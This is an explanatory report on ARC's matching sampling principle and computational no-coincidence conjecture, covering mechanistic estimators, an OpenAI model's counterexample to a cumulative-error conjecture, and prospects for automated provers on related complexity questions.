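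The Phase 2 entry in the table comes from *Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo. The entry tracked third-order cumulants and reached a squared error of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ with a quarter of the budget. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the winners were due on 15 November. ARC awards separate prizes for ideas at its own discretion. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling, so these prizes can't show which approach is more accurate.

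Phase 1 shows that the known mechanistic estimators do badly on deep networks, even with random weights and many people working on the problem. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that a good enough mechanistic estimator exists.

### How the principle differs from the conjecture

ARC's matching sampling principle and its conjecture both concern a single program that must handle every circuit or network, however contrived, with the help of short advice. In the conjecture, the verifier $V$ accepts or rejects, and for 99% of random circuits it must reject the circuit no matter what advice it receives. In the principle, $G$ returns a number, which may be wrong if the advice is bad. $G$ also has much less time, since it must finish about as quickly as a sampler, while $V$ may take any polynomial number of steps. Mathematicians could try to prove or refute the conjecture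 today, but they can't do this for the principle until someone defines "mechanistic".

A good estimator wouldn't automatically give us a verifier. Take a reversible circuit $C$ on $3n$ bits, and let $M(c,x)$ be 1 if $C$ turns $x$ followed by $n$ zeros into a string that ends in $c$. For a circuit without much structure, the average over $x$ is close to $2^{-n}$ for every ending $c$. Property P means that the average is exactly 0 when $c$ consists of $n$ zeros. If $G$ still output $2^{-n}$ for that $c$, it would be wrong in one context out of $2^n$, which would add only $2^{-3n}$ to its mean squared error. For $n=20$ this is about $10^{-18}$, while a sampler with 10,000 samples has a mean squared error of about $10^{-10}$, so $G$ could match sampling without detecting P.

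If we instead asked $G$ only about the ending with $n$ zeros, the advice could just be that the average is 0, and $G$ wouldn't have to check it.

Both ideas still depend on the belief that anything too surprising to be luck has a reason short enough to write down. ARC's successes with random networks hardly test this belief, because those networks need no advice. Testing it properly would require networks with structure to explain.

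### Trained networks, recurrent networks and real data

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random, and the inductive step would update the advice each time training changes the weights. Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because only the low-order cumulants matter in them. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many high-order cumulants to track them all, so the advice would have to identify the important ones.

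By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights from that layer to the output. A polynomial in the inputs approximates the network's output before its final activation function. The advice can contain the polynomial's coefficients if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples $G$ is compared against. ARC believed that an explaining algorithm could learn these coefficients during training. The mean, variance and higher cumulants of the output are then infinite sums of products of the coefficients. ARC could approximate these sums by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but had no method fast enough for more moderate sizes.

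For deeper trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has suggested that the advice could describe a more structured distribution from which the final weights look like a random draw, so that $G$ could treat the trained network as a random one. ARC doesn't think this works as it stands, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the structure that matters might appear only in the scrambled weights. Even tiny trained networks can be hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each that nobody has interpreted.

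Recurrent networks are difficult even when their weights are random. They apply the same weights at every step, so a pattern can reinforce itself, and large enough networks can run any computer program. An estimator that matched sampling on random programs would have to converge, given enough time, to the right answer for every program, including those with intricate structure. Since it would receive no advice, it would presumably have to search for that structure itself. ARC therefore thinks solving the problem for random recurrent networks could be a major step towards the full principle.

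In Winer's account of the agenda, ARC hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model, turn that structure into advice, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The results so far supply some of the estimators, but ARC also needs tools that find the structure and a mathematically defined score for how good an output is, even if the score is too slow to compute in practice. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional extra.

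The procedure also has to work for the inputs that people actually give a model. ARC's estimators assume inputs drawn from a distribution with a simple formula, such as a normal distribution, but developers know the distribution of real requests only through a large number of examples. No analysis of a network's weights could prove that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" in the text it will read. ARC hopes to learn simple facts like this from data and deduce the model's behaviour from them. It would have to avoid learning "this model always behaves well" as another such fact, since that would bring back the assumption the approach is meant to avoid. ARC proposes to do this by preferring simple facts, because a statement about everything a model does is about as complicated as the model itself.

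## December 2026: An AI model refutes a stronger conjecture

On 4 December 2026 ARC announced that an internal OpenAI model had refuted a conjecture that ARC had been studying for about six months. The matching sampling principle is that some mechanistic estimator is always at least as accurate as random sampling when both use the same amount of compute. The refuted conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator is always strictly more accurate, by enough to have a finite "cumulative squared error", which is infinite for sampling.

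Hilton and colleagues were about to release a paper on the conjecture when the model found the counterexample. They published the paper in roughly its original form and reported the counterexample alongside it.

### Adding up the errors at every budget

In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical series by a former employee, an ARC researcher explains that the group now thinks of an estimator as a family of programs, one for each computational budget. Let $G_m$ be an estimate that costs about as much as $m$ runs of a network, and let $\mu$ be the network's true average output. The cumulative squared error is the sum of the mean squared errors at all budgets:

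$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} E\big[(G_m-\mu)^2\big].$$

If the network's output has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ random samples has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/m$. The total for sampling is therefore

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\cdots\right),$$

which grows without limit, though slowly. It reaches $14.4\,\sigma^2$ after a million terms and $28.2\,\sigma^2$ after a trillion.

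An estimator that was a thousand times more accurate than sampling at every budget would still have an infinite total error, because a thousandth of an infinite sum is infinite. For the total to be finite, the advantage has to keep growing with the budget. An error of $1/(m \ln m)$ is slightly too large to give a finite total, but $1/(m (\ln m)^2)$ is small enough. This is why Hilton and colleagues describe the conjectured gain as a logarithmic speed-up. The gain would be modest in practice, since $\ln m$ is only about 9 for a budget of 10,000 runs.

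If a computation has finitely many possible inputs, one can eventually try them all, and the error is then zero. The useful question is therefore whether the total stays below a fixed bound as the computation gets larger. For sampling it doesn't, because with $n$ input bits the total up to a budget of $2^n$ runs is about $0.69n\sigma^2$.

Winer has an example from number theory in which a mechanistic estimator does much better. The Liouville function $\lambda(i)$ is $+1$ when $i$ has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and $-1$ when it has an odd number. For example, $\lambda(12) = -1$ because $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$ has three prime factors. The task is to estimate the average of $\lambda$ over the first $N = 2^{30}$ whole numbers. A sampler evaluates $\lambda$ at $m$ random numbers and divides the sum by $m$. A mechanistic estimator can evaluate $\lambda$ at the same numbers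 but divide the sum by $N$, because it starts from an estimate of 0 and treats the values it has computed as no evidence about the others.

Suppose the values of $\lambda$ behave like independent coin flips. The sampler's mean squared error is then about $1/m$. The mechanistic estimator's error comes only from the $N-m$ numbers it hasn't evaluated, so its mean squared error is $(N-m)/N^2$. After 1,000 evaluations, the mechanistic estimator's mean squared error is about $10^{-9}$, compared with $10^{-3}$ for the sampler. Adding up the errors for every budget from 1 to $N$ gives about 21 for the sampler and $\frac12$ for the mechanistic estimator. For $N = 2^{60}$, the sampler's total rises to 42 and the mechanistic estimator's stays at $\frac12$.

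Winer wrote in June 2026 that the independence assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is equivalent only to a weaker statement, that the sum of the first $N$ values grows no faster than $N^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The November 2026 proof therefore shows that 0 is a good starting estimate, but not that the values are independent. Hilton and colleagues hoped to find accurate estimators for many other computations by identifying independent contributions and adding them up.

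### A formal substitute for "mechanistic"

ARC cared about such a small speed-up because it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Without one, an AI system can't prove that an estimator is mechanistic or search for one that is. Finite cumulative squared error, however, is a precise mathematical condition. If some mechanistic estimator always met this condition, ARC might have been able to find mechanistic estimators just by having AI systems search for estimators that meet it.

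The test has a weakness that doesn't depend on the counterexample. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs evenly, often pass it too. To estimate the average of $x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, for example, one could divide the interval into $m$ equal parts and use the midpoint of each. The error is exactly $1/(12m^2)$, so the squared errors add up to

$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{144\,m^4} \approx 0.0075.$$

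With ten chosen points the error is 0.0008, while ten random points typically give about 0.09. But the method assumes that the function behaves between the chosen points as it does at them, which a mechanistic estimator must never do. It would miss a narrow spike between two points. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* found only a small advantage for quasi-Monte Carlo on ARC's random networks, but the formal test doesn't require a large one.

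ARC expects mechanistic estimators to match these more sophisticated samplers too. Suppose a sampler uses random bits $r$ to produce an estimate that is right on average. The whole sampler is then a computation with random input $r$, and its average output is the quantity we want. By the matching sampling principle, some mechanistic estimator can estimate that average at least as accurately as running the sampler. If this is right, quasi-Monte Carlo doesn't undermine the principle, but the formal test still can't distinguish the two kinds of estimator.

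Squared error is also a poor guide for rare events. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a mean squared error means little unless compared with the size of the quantity being estimated. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, an estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of only $10^{-12}$. Over the first million budgets, its errors add up to $10^{-6}$, about a fourteenth of the total for sampling, even though it never detects any risk. Its total becomes infinite only because the sum includes budgets far beyond a million runs.

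ARC had a similar hope for the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Before it opened, Hilton wrote that ARC suspected it could extract useful insights from algorithms with very low error for their budget. Sampling methods succeeded in Phase 1, which showed that methods that aren't mechanistic can do well when entries are judged only by a numerical score.

### Where ARC achieved the speed-up

Hilton and colleagues found several mechanistic estimators with a finite cumulative squared error. One estimates the fraction of settings that satisfy a random $k$-CNF formula, a list of clauses that each restrict $k$ variables. It builds on a method from *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) for estimating averages of products with many random factors.

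That method uses the randomness of the remaining clauses to decide what to keep after adding each clause. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the setting $x$ satisfies every clause so far and 0 otherwise, and let $t(x)$ be the same for the clauses still to come. The estimator needs the average of $h(x)t(x)$. Before using the particular clauses in $t$, it can calculate how $t(x)$ and $t(y)$ are related on average for any two settings $x$ and $y$. It then uses standard linear algebra to split $h$ into components and rank them by how much they are likely to affect the final average. It keeps as many of the top-ranked components as its budget allows. For random clauses, the components it keeps mostly describe small groups of variables.

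Another estimator is for contractions of random tensors. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a matrix is a tensor with two. Contracting several tensors means multiplying their entries and summing over the indices they share, as in

$$\sum_{i,j,k} A_{ij}B_{jk}C_{ki}.$$

If each index takes 100 values, this sum has a million terms, and each additional index multiplies that number by 100. A sampler picks terms at random. Hilton had earlier explained that contractions like these appear in ARC's algorithm for wide random networks, and that harder networks seem to require more of them.

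Hilton and colleagues also achieved the speed-up for a sequence of linear operators, which amounts to a network whose layers only multiply by matrices. The task is to estimate the covariances between the outputs when the inputs are random. If the network has $n$ inputs, running it $n$ times, with one input switched on each time, is enough to work it out exactly, so the difficulty is to do well with fewer than $n$ runs. ARC's estimator works for any choice of matrices. This is closer to what the matching sampling principle requires than a result about random weights, although a linear network is far simpler than a real one.

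### How the counterexample works

The internal OpenAI model found both the counterexample and the disproof during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI. Lama Ahmad and Gabriel Wu assisted from OpenAI. Wu is also a co-author of ARC's work on random products. ARC has not written a full explanation, but it published a short summary that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote from the internal model's output. ARC reports that GPT-6 Astra can readily reconstruct a counterexample from this summary.

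The counterexample uses a setting in which a program has access to a random oracle, a huge table of random bits. Only lookups in the table are counted, so the program can do any amount of other computation. Because the bits are random, the program can determine a bit only by looking it up.

Each input follows a path through $B$ layers, where $B$ is a large power of two. At each layer the path is in one of $B$ states, and a random map determines the next state. The output is $+1$ if the path ends in one half of the states and $-1$ if it ends in the other half. At each layer the inputs are divided into groups, and each group has its own map. All inputs share one map at the last layer. The layer before has $B^4$ maps, the one before that has $B^8$, and so on back to the first layer.

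An estimator that adds up independent contributions can start at the last layer, whose map has $B$ entries, and work backwards. If a layer's maps have $N$ entries in total, the estimator takes $N$ steps to read them, and its mean squared error is about $1/N$ until it has read most of them. The layer therefore adds about $\frac12$ to the sum of the errors, however large $N$ is, as with the Liouville function. With $B$ layers, the sum is roughly $B/2$.

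This sum counts budgets in entries, whereas the cumulative squared error counts them in runs. If each run reads one entry per layer, it uses $B$ entries. Dividing the sum by $B$ then gives about $\frac12$, and the conjecture holds. The OpenAI model found a way to reduce the number of entries each run uses without helping the estimator nearly as much.

The runs that use less computation depend on paths that merge. If two paths through the same maps reach the same state at the same layer, they stay together from then on. Two particular paths typically take around $B$ layers to meet, because their chance of meeting at each layer is only $1/B$. But a path usually meets one of many others within about $\sqrt{B}$ layers, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

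A program can use this to skip most of a path:

1. From every layer, it prepares a path that starts in state 1 and continues for $B^{4/5}$ layers.
2. It follows the path it actually wants until this meets a prepared path that started after the search began, and then jumps to the end of the prepared path.
3. It repeats the search and the jump until it is near the last layer, and follows the rest of the path directly.
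4. If any search takes more than $B^{3/5}$ steps, it gives up and returns 0. The chance of this shrinks faster than $1/B$ as $B$ grows.

About $B^{1/5}$ jumps are enough, and each search takes at most $B^{3/5}$ steps, so the searches take about $B^{4/5}$ steps in total. Preparing the paths takes another $B^{4/5}$ rounds, and in each round the program reads one entry from every layer.

A round would normally take as much work as $B$ entries, so the shortcut would take more work than following the whole path. The model therefore disguised each bit of the maps as the output of a calculation on many oracle bits. The disguised bit is 1 if at least one of about $0.69 \times 2^b$ groups of $b$ oracle bits is all 1s, which makes it almost a fair coin flip. For $b=10$ there are 709 groups, and the bit is 0 with probability 50.02%.

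If we choose one disguised bit from each layer, their patterns all share a block of oracle bits. A single 0 in that block rules out all $B$ of these patterns at once. The program usually finds a 0 after a few look-ups, so a whole round takes little more work than a single entry. At least half of every pattern is private, and as $b$ grows the disguised bits behave increasingly like independent bits.

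Cheap rounds are of little use to the estimator. The layers differ so much in size that only one of them matters much at any given budget, and a round reads just one entry from that layer. Its errors therefore still add up to about $B/2$ when we count budgets in rounds. But a run now costs only about $B^{4/5}$ rounds, so the cumulative squared error is proportional to

$$\frac{B}{B^{4/5}} = B^{1/5}.$$

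It doubles each time $B$ becomes 32 times larger, and no fixed bound can hold for every $B$.

This calculation explains the problem for one natural estimator, but a disproof has to exclude every estimator in this setting, which is much harder. A mistake would be easy to miss in such an intricate construction, but ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, so confidence in it doesn't depend on anyone having followed every step. ARC's researchers also understand it well enough to be confident that it is a fundamental obstacle and doesn't just exploit a loophole in the wording.

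### What the counterexample refutes

The counterexample disproves Conjecture 4.2 in ARC's paper, which reformulates Conjecture 4.1, "random oracle error sum". Both conjectures count only look-ups, whereas the paper's main conjecture, Conjecture 2.1, concerns computation time. Hilton and colleagues consider Conjecture 2.1 very likely false, but disproving it may require an unproved assumption about computational hardness. In an actual computation, a short program might have to generate the random-looking bits, and an estimator could analyse that program instead of looking the bits up. The assumption would be that no fast estimator can gain much by analysing the program.

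The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling. By the rough calculation above, the estimator in the counterexample is more accurate than sampling at every budget, by a factor of at least about $B^{4/5}$. But the budgets go up to about $B^{4B}$ runs, and the logarithm of that number is larger than $B$, so a logarithmic speed-up at the largest budgets would have to be larger than the one this estimator achieves.

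ARC can also still hope to do much better than sampling on particular networks. The researcher who described the family of estimators expected ARC to be able to predict, more accurately than by playing out games, how much a chess model's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen. A specially constructed family of random computations doesn't rule this out, but it means that ARC can't derive such an advantage from a general rule that applies to every computation.

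Hilton and colleagues see the result as evidence against finding any simple formal substitute for the matching sampling principle, and against their way of identifying independent contributions. They became only slightly less confident in the principle itself and in ARC's overall plans. That seems a reasonable response to the counterexample, but the principle remains as hard to test as before. ARC still sometimes gives AI systems the goal of strictly beating sampling, because many of its mechanistic estimators do so, but it no longer treats this line of research as a priority.

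### ARC's view of the effort

ARC's researchers and visitors spent about a person-year working on the conjecture. ARC now considers this a strategic mistake that it could have recognised at the time. Its main reason is that AI systems would predictably have a good chance of solving such a formal problem soon.

Hilton had made a similar forecast himself in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025). He thought it plausible that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI would be vastly better than humans at mathematics but still worse at most office jobs. By "vastly better" he meant that an AI could prove or disprove within a couple of hours any statement that a human mathematician could settle in about ten years. His main reason was that computers can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes it much easier to train AI systems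 to find them. He expected such AI to speed up mathematical research on AI alignment considerably, though he thought philosophical obstacles might remain. One reader replied that the harder part of mathematics may be deciding what to prove.

In 2026, Hilton wrote in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that if anything he had underestimated the pace. He expected AI to be superhuman at purely formal problems, such as proving theorems, before the end of the decade.

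ARC's self-criticism is fair when applied to the months it spent trying to settle a precisely stated conjecture. But some of its effort was probably necessary, since the OpenAI model could refute the conjecture only after someone had stated it precisely. The paper's estimators also remain valid. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

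## Can automated provers or counterexample search settle the conjecture?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture. An OpenAI model had just refuted ARC's conjecture about beating random sampling, but the older no-coincidence conjecture is much harder to refute because of its logical form. ARC also suspects that if it is true, nobody can prove it from the usual axioms of mathematics. Automated provers have a better chance with several smaller, related problems.

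### Why one circuit cannot refute the conjecture

A single object can refute some conjectures. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a map from a space to itself that is defined by polynomials can be undone by other polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. A counterexample is a map with such a determinant and two points that it sends to the same place, and a computer can check both by arithmetic. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that an AI system found a counterexample in 2026. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed because he thought it mostly showed that there are a lot of polynomials to check.

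Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Refuting it took infinitely many sets of points. The *erdos-unit-distance-comparator* page on Reservoir, the package index for Lean, gives Alpöge's 2026 theorem that for every constant $C$ there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with more than $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs one unit apart.

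ARC's conjecture is different again, because it begins by claiming that a program exists:

$$\exists V:\ \big(\forall C \text{ with P},\ \exists \pi:\ V(C,\pi)=1\big)\ \text{ and }\ \Pr_C\big[\exists \pi:\ V(C,\pi)=1\big]\le 1\%.$$

The verifier $V$ runs in polynomial time and the hint $\pi$ has polynomial length. If someone finds a circuit with property P that $V$ rejects for every $\pi$, we can add it to a list of circuits that $V$ accepts. We can do this for any finite number of circuits, so a refutation has to show that every polynomial-time verifier fails at infinitely many sizes, either by missing a circuit with P or by accepting more than 1% of random circuits.

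Counterexample search can still refute a particular verifier. Once someone fixes $V$ and the limits on its running time and hints, a computer could in principle test it at each $n$ by trying every circuit of a given size with every hint. If the verifier is wrong, this search will eventually find a failure. But there are infinitely many possible verifiers, so eliminating them one at a time would never refute the conjecture.

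### A refutation would separate NP from coNP

If NP equalled coNP, every circuit with property P would have a short certificate, so some verifier would accept exactly the circuits with P. This verifier would satisfy the conjecture as long as at most 1% of random circuits have P.

The earlier bound on that share, about $2^{-n}$, is below 1% from $n=7$ onwards. It assumed that the outputs on any two inputs are independent, but near-independence is enough. If the joint distribution of any two outputs differs from the independent case by at most $\varepsilon$, the average square of the number of inputs that violate P changes by at most $2^{4n}\varepsilon$, because there are $2^{4n}$ ordered pairs of inputs. The theorem of Gay and colleagues for two inputs and $3n$ wires allows $\varepsilon = 2^{-6n}$, so the error is at most $2^{-2n}$, far too small to affect the bound.

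The theorem applies only to circuits that are deep enough. Gay and colleagues place their gates on neighbouring wires. For gates on randomly chosen wires, *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* credits He and O'Donnell with a bound that requires roughly $n^2$ gates here, ignoring logarithmic factors. ARC's circuits have $n^3$ gates. Their layers differ slightly from both models, but nobody seems to expect the difference to matter.

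If NP equals coNP, the conjecture is true for large $n$. Refuting it without extra assumptions would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ. It would also prove that the complexity class P (not the property P) differs from NP. If the two classes were equal, a program could answer every NP question quickly and, by swapping "yes" and "no", every coNP question too, so NP would equal coNP.

De Bona draws the same conclusion in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. He adds that the conjecture should therefore be rather hard to disprove, although he leans towards thinking it is false. Because his version counts only circuits that lack P, the argument works for it even if P is common.

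Proving NP ≠ coNP would not be enough for a refutation, because it would only exclude verifiers that never make mistakes.

### Families of counterexamples

One reader of ARC's post argued that nobody could prove that a family of circuits is a counterexample. Suppose a fast program prints a circuit $C_n$ for each $n$, and someone proves that all the circuits have property P. The proof has a fixed length, so the hint for $C_n$ can consist of the program, the proof and the number $n$. This is the earlier argument about replaying a generator's random choices, with $n$ in place of the random bits.

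Neyman replied that this only rules out constructive refutations. Someone might show that for every $V$ there is a circuit with P that $V$ misses, without being able to produce one. Counting arguments often work like this. There are far more Boolean functions on $n$ bits than small circuits, so most functions have no small circuit, but this argument doesn't identify any such function.

For a given $V$, we could even define a missed circuit precisely, as the alphabetically first circuit on $3n$ wires that has P and that $V$ rejects with every hint. An exhaustive search would find it, but a record of the search would be exponentially long, so it couldn't serve as a hint.

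A refutation of this kind is easy if we replace circuits with arbitrary permutations and let $V$ access a permutation only by looking up its outputs. A random permutation has about $2^n$ inputs that violate P. We can repair each one by swapping its output with that of a random input, chosen so that neither that input nor its output ends in $n$ zeros. The repaired permutation has P, so $V$ must accept it with some hint. Each lookup has only about a $2^{-n}$ chance of hitting a swapped entry. If none does, $V$ gets the same outputs from the original permutation and accepts it with the same hint. For $n=40$ and a million lookups, the chance that $V$ hits a swapped entry is about one in a million, so $V$ accepts nearly every random permutation.

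This doesn't count against ARC's conjecture, but it means a proof must use the fact that $C$ has a short description. There are $(2^{3n})!$ permutations of $3n$-bit strings, so many that a huge number have P by chance, and the no-coincidence principle doesn't predict that those have a reason. Hilton and colleagues face the same gap between lookups and actual computation with the OpenAI model's counterexample. For the no-coincidence conjecture, closing the gap is at least as hard as separating NP from coNP.

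### What a proof would need

To prove the conjecture, one would normally describe a verifier $V$ and show that it meets both conditions. Showing that $V$ rejects 99% of random circuits might be manageable, since this only concerns typical circuits. The other condition means that every circuit $V$ rejects for every hint has an input that violates P. For $n=20$, $V$ must reject at least 99% of about $2^{186{,}000}$ circuits, and the proof would have to show that each rejected circuit has such an input.

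Bounds on probabilities don't achieve this. Near-independence for four inputs at a time implies that at most about 3 in a trillion circuits have P when $n=20$. That still allows around $2^{186{,}000}$ exceptions, because dividing the number of circuits by a trillion lowers the exponent by only about 40.

Some of these exceptions might have P by chance. We can estimate how many to expect by assuming that circuits without special structure behave like random permutations. For $n=16$, ARC's recipe can produce about $2^{92{,}700}$ circuits, and a random permutation has P with probability about $2^{-94{,}550}$. The expected number of such circuits is therefore around $10^{-555}$, and larger sizes add almost nothing. We can be practically certain that there are none, but a proof would still have to rule them out.

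The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that settling the conjecture is impossible. It therefore thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, meaning that no one can prove or refute it from those axioms. Dyson took the same view of his statement about powers of two and five. The mathematician John Conway called statements with convincing heuristic arguments "probvious". ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works.

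For smaller circuits, the estimate is very different. At $n=15$, it gives about $2^{28{,}500}$ circuits that have P by luck. These don't threaten the conjecture, because $V$ can check them by brute force. Luck becomes plausible only when the number of gates reaches a few percent of $2^n$. Trying all $2^{2n}$ relevant inputs then takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of gates, which is polynomial. So $V$ never needs a reason for wholly unstructured circuits of that size, and there should be no wholly unstructured circuits with P that have fewer gates.

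If ARC is right that the conjecture is independent of ZFC, automated provers could search forever without finding a proof. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, but there is no obvious reason its extra strength would help exclude lucky circuits. The best available evidence for the conjecture would then be a specific verifier for which every attempt to find a missed circuit fails.

### Problems that machines could attack

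A prover could look for a verifier that makes the conjecture true for an uninteresting reason, such as a clever sampling method. The natural approach of using known random hashing methods fails, because they can convince a fast program that a set is large only when the alternative is a noticeably smaller set. A circuit with P has $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros and don't violate P, while a typical random circuit has about $2^{2n}-2^n$. For $n=20$ these differ by only one part in a million, and the relative difference shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. If a prover found such a verifier and proved that it works, the conjecture would be true and ARC would have been wrong about independence, but we would have learned little about whether surprising behaviour has structural reasons.

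We can make more gradual progress on restricted classes of circuits. $V$ can decide P for affine circuits by solving linear equations. If the circuit also has $t$ Toffoli gates, $V$ can try all $2^t$ combinations of values for the gates' first bits and solve a set of linear equations for each. This works because once a Toffoli gate's first bit is fixed, the gate either does nothing or adds the second bit to the third, and both are linear. With 20 Toffoli gates, there are about a million sets of equations. $V$ needs no hint, and it runs in polynomial time as long as $t$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the circuit's size.

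A prover could try to extend this to larger $t$, where the result would have to rely partly on hints. ARC's circuits are far beyond the easy range. Only 1 in 30 of the reversible three-bit gates is affine, so a circuit with $n=20$ has about 7,700 non-affine gates. Success on a class of circuits would be real evidence for the conjecture if P is hard to decide on that class, but otherwise it would provide as little evidence as the earlier results about triangles and permanents.

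Very shallow circuits would be a poor choice of class because many of them satisfy P. If a circuit has only a few layers and many wires, one of the input's final zeros will probably come out as a 1 on one of the last $n$ wires.

A prover could probably refute the neural-network version of the conjecture as Dunbar and Aaronson stated it, because its surprising property isn't rare. Let $X$ be the number of inputs that give an all-negative output. The weights in the last layer are equally likely to be positive or negative, so the mean of $X$ is exactly 1. Since $X$ is a whole number, values above 1 have to be balanced by zeros:

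$$\Pr[X=0] = \sum_{k\ge2}(k-1)\Pr[X=k] \ \ge\ \Pr[X\ge2].$$

If at least two inputs give all-negative outputs in more than 1% of large networks, the surprising property holds in more than 1% of them, and no verifier can meet both of the conjecture's conditions. This refutation would show only that the conjecture's statement needs repair. It would not prove that NP ≠ coNP, because the argument from a refutation to that result requires the property to be rare.

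A proof that the conjecture implies NP = coNP may be the most informative target. It would count heavily against the conjecture, and finding it wouldn't require separating any complexity classes. De Bona's amplification is a step in this direction, and he suggests that experiments might support the Reduction-Regularity assumption it depends on. Neyman's doubts about an easy proof come from his intuition about the no-coincidence principle, not from a known obstacle.

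One could also try to refute the conjecture under a cryptographic assumption. Suppose there is a way to choose random circuits with P such that no polynomial-time program can distinguish them from ordinary random circuits, even with hints. A verifier that accepts every circuit with P would then have to accept nearly every random circuit, so the conjecture would be false.

Ordinary cryptographic assumptions aren't strong enough for this, because they concern programs that receive no hints. The circuits also couldn't come from a fast generator that provably guarantees P, because the generator's random bits would serve as a hint. The closest existing assumption, from Canetti and colleagues, concerns long random circuits that compute a known function. Nobody knows how to sample these circuits efficiently. Someone would have to extend the assumption to programs with hints and choose the function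 carefully. A row of NOT gates wouldn't work, since $V$ could run the circuit once and see that every bit had flipped. The result would show that the conjecture and the new assumption can't both be true, and people might reasonably doubt the assumption rather than the conjecture.

Exhaustive search at small $n$ is the easiest option and probably the least useful. If circuits behave like random permutations, about 1 in 10,000 has P when $n=3$, 1 in 26 million when $n=4$ and 1 in 220 trillion when $n=5$. By $n=6$ it is about 1 in $10^{28}$, too few for random sampling to find.

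At these sizes, most circuits from ARC's recipe that have P should have it by luck. For $n=4$, a circuit is billions of times more likely to have P by luck than because a zero travels from wire to wire through all 16 layers and comes out as a 1. Neyman reported that the small circuits ARC examined had obvious structure, but he was answering a question about circuits with only $n$ layers. With 4 layers instead of 16, a travelling bit produces P in about 1 circuit in 28,000, far more often than luck does. So whether a small search finds explanations depends largely on the number of layers, and neither result is much evidence about large $n$.

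Before anyone gives the conjecture to an automated prover, it would be useful to state it in Lean. The Reservoir page for the unit-distance theorem gives an example. A short file defines the count of unit distances and states the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. A separate program confirms that the full library proves exactly that statement, so a human needs to check only the short file.

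A short file stating the conjecture for a prover would have to define reversible circuits, polynomial time and ARC's random distribution, and mistakes in it could make the problem worthless. If the file required $V$ to work for every $n$, a prover could immediately refute that version using $n=1$. If it allowed only Toffoli gates, the conjecture would be trivially true. Writing the statement would not by itself settle the conjecture, but the people writing it would have to choose between the two readings of the 99% condition and say how large $n$ must be.

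### The complexity results of late 2026

AI systems have recently settled major questions in both ways relevant here, by finding an algorithm and by proving that none exists. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof checked in Lean (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of three-variable clauses can all be true at once, takes exponential time in the number of variables. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both refutations produced a faster algorithm than the hypothesis allowed, and someone might similarly prove ARC's conjecture by producing a verifier.

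The new algorithms don't necessarily make P easier to decide. Translating one of ARC's circuits with $n=20$ into a 3-SAT problem takes about 24,000 variables, one for each input wire and each gate output. But only 40 input bits are free, so one can instead try all $2^{40}$ inputs. For large $n$, a 3-SAT algorithm is faster than trying every input only if the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of variables. Even then, a "yes" answer would come with a polynomial-length certificate only if the algorithm ran in polynomial time.

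The refutation makes arguments from hardness assumptions look less secure. Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments lost their support within a day. A refutation of ARC's conjecture that relied on a new cryptographic assumption would carry the same risk.

The November result is closer to what an unconditional refutation would require. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix over ordinary numbers. Like a refutation of ARC's conjecture, this rules out every efficient method at once. But it concerns arithmetic on numbers, whereas ARC's verifiers can perform any operation on bits and receive hints. VP ≠ VNP isn't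 known to imply P ≠ NP, let alone NP ≠ coNP.

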